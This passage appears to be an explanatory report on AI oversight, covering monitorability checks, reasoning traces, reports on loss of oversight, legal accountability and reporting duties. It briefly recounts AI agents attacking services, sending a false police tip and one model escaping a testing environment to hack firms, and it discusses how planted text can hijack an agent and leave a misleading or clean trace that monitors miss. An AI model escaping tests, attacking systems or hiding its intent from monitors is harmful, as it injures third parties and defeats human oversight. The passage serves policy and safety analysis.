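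On 1 December OpenAI went further and proposed that AI developers adopt shared limits, with safety checks before they build more capable systems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI wants the first check to concern monitorability. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass. OpenAI also suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold.

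### Arguments that expire

A safety case can become wrong when the model changes, even if nobody edits the document. For example, it may rely on a monitor that misses 5% of hijacked runs, and that rate may rise to 30% with the next model. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, warned about this problem in May 2026, before Astra's release. It recommends that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims depend on, track those properties and forecast whether they will last, so that the arguments "do not silently expire".

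The report draws on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. According to the report, written reasoning is the most informative signal that monitors now have, but it is under significant pressure. The report describes watching actions as a minimum that isn't sufficient alone, and methods that examine a model's internals as promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a shorter account of the findings, adds that the pressures could compound, and that some loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the relevant properties.

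The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in internal states will replace today's models, and about whether monitoring and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm. The second question matters a great deal for planted text, because if controls on actions are enough, a company can prevent harm even if it learns little from a clean trace.

In a personal note, Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and writes that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things. This is less reassuring about a hijacked agent, which may treat the harmful task as part of its job.

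Taylor and colleagues also advise developers to keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training, and to choose ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources they do train on. By the same principle, a company should keep at least one source of evidence that outsiders can't write to. The report recommends logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. For the bill-paying agent, those logs would have to include the invoice as it was when the agent read it.

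Written reasoning is also among the most persuasive evidence for decision-makers, according to the report. That is useful when a trace is accurate, but a planted admission would be persuasive too.

### Who answers for the agent

Traces matter after an incident because people want to know who was responsible. In *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of scrutiny. The paper opens with that year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, and a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a real police department. Google's Gemini also broke out of a testing environment run by another company and hacked several firms.

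The law often treats a deliberate act differently from an accident, and an agent's written reasoning is the most direct record of what it was trying to do. Without that record, a developer can more easily call an attack a malfunction, and an injured party has less evidence to dispute that claim.

A trace that an outsider has shaped can point to the wrong person. If the bill-paying agent wrote that the user had approved the second transfer, the user seems responsible. If planted text made the agent write that it wanted to steal the money, the developer seems responsible. In both cases an investigator needs the invoice to see where the idea came from. Some questions of responsibility can't be settled without a readable trace, but the trace alone isn't enough. If a company keeps the trace but deletes tool outputs such as the invoice, the remaining record may be misleading.

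### What developers have to report

The 2025 position paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer turning down a small gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much less readable. It also accepts that other considerations may sometimes matter more. For instance, grading a model's reasoning during training might be worthwhile for safety even if it made the trace less informative.

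The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires part of this reporting from companies that have signed it. TNW reports that signatories, including OpenAI, must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. It must cover the company's evaluations, its measures to reduce risk, and reports from outside evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that people outside the company can judge the results themselves.

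OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles its duties under the EU rules and California's law on frontier AI. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

Five samples can help an outside reader understand how an evaluation worked, but they reveal little about rare failures. If one run in 1,000 is hijacked, the chance that five random runs include a hijacked one is about 0.5%. If the samples omit the reasoning, the reader also can't check what information a monitor had. For planted text, more useful figures would be the share of successful hijacks that left a clean trace, remeasured for each new model, and the share of sound runs that outsiders could make look like misbehavior.
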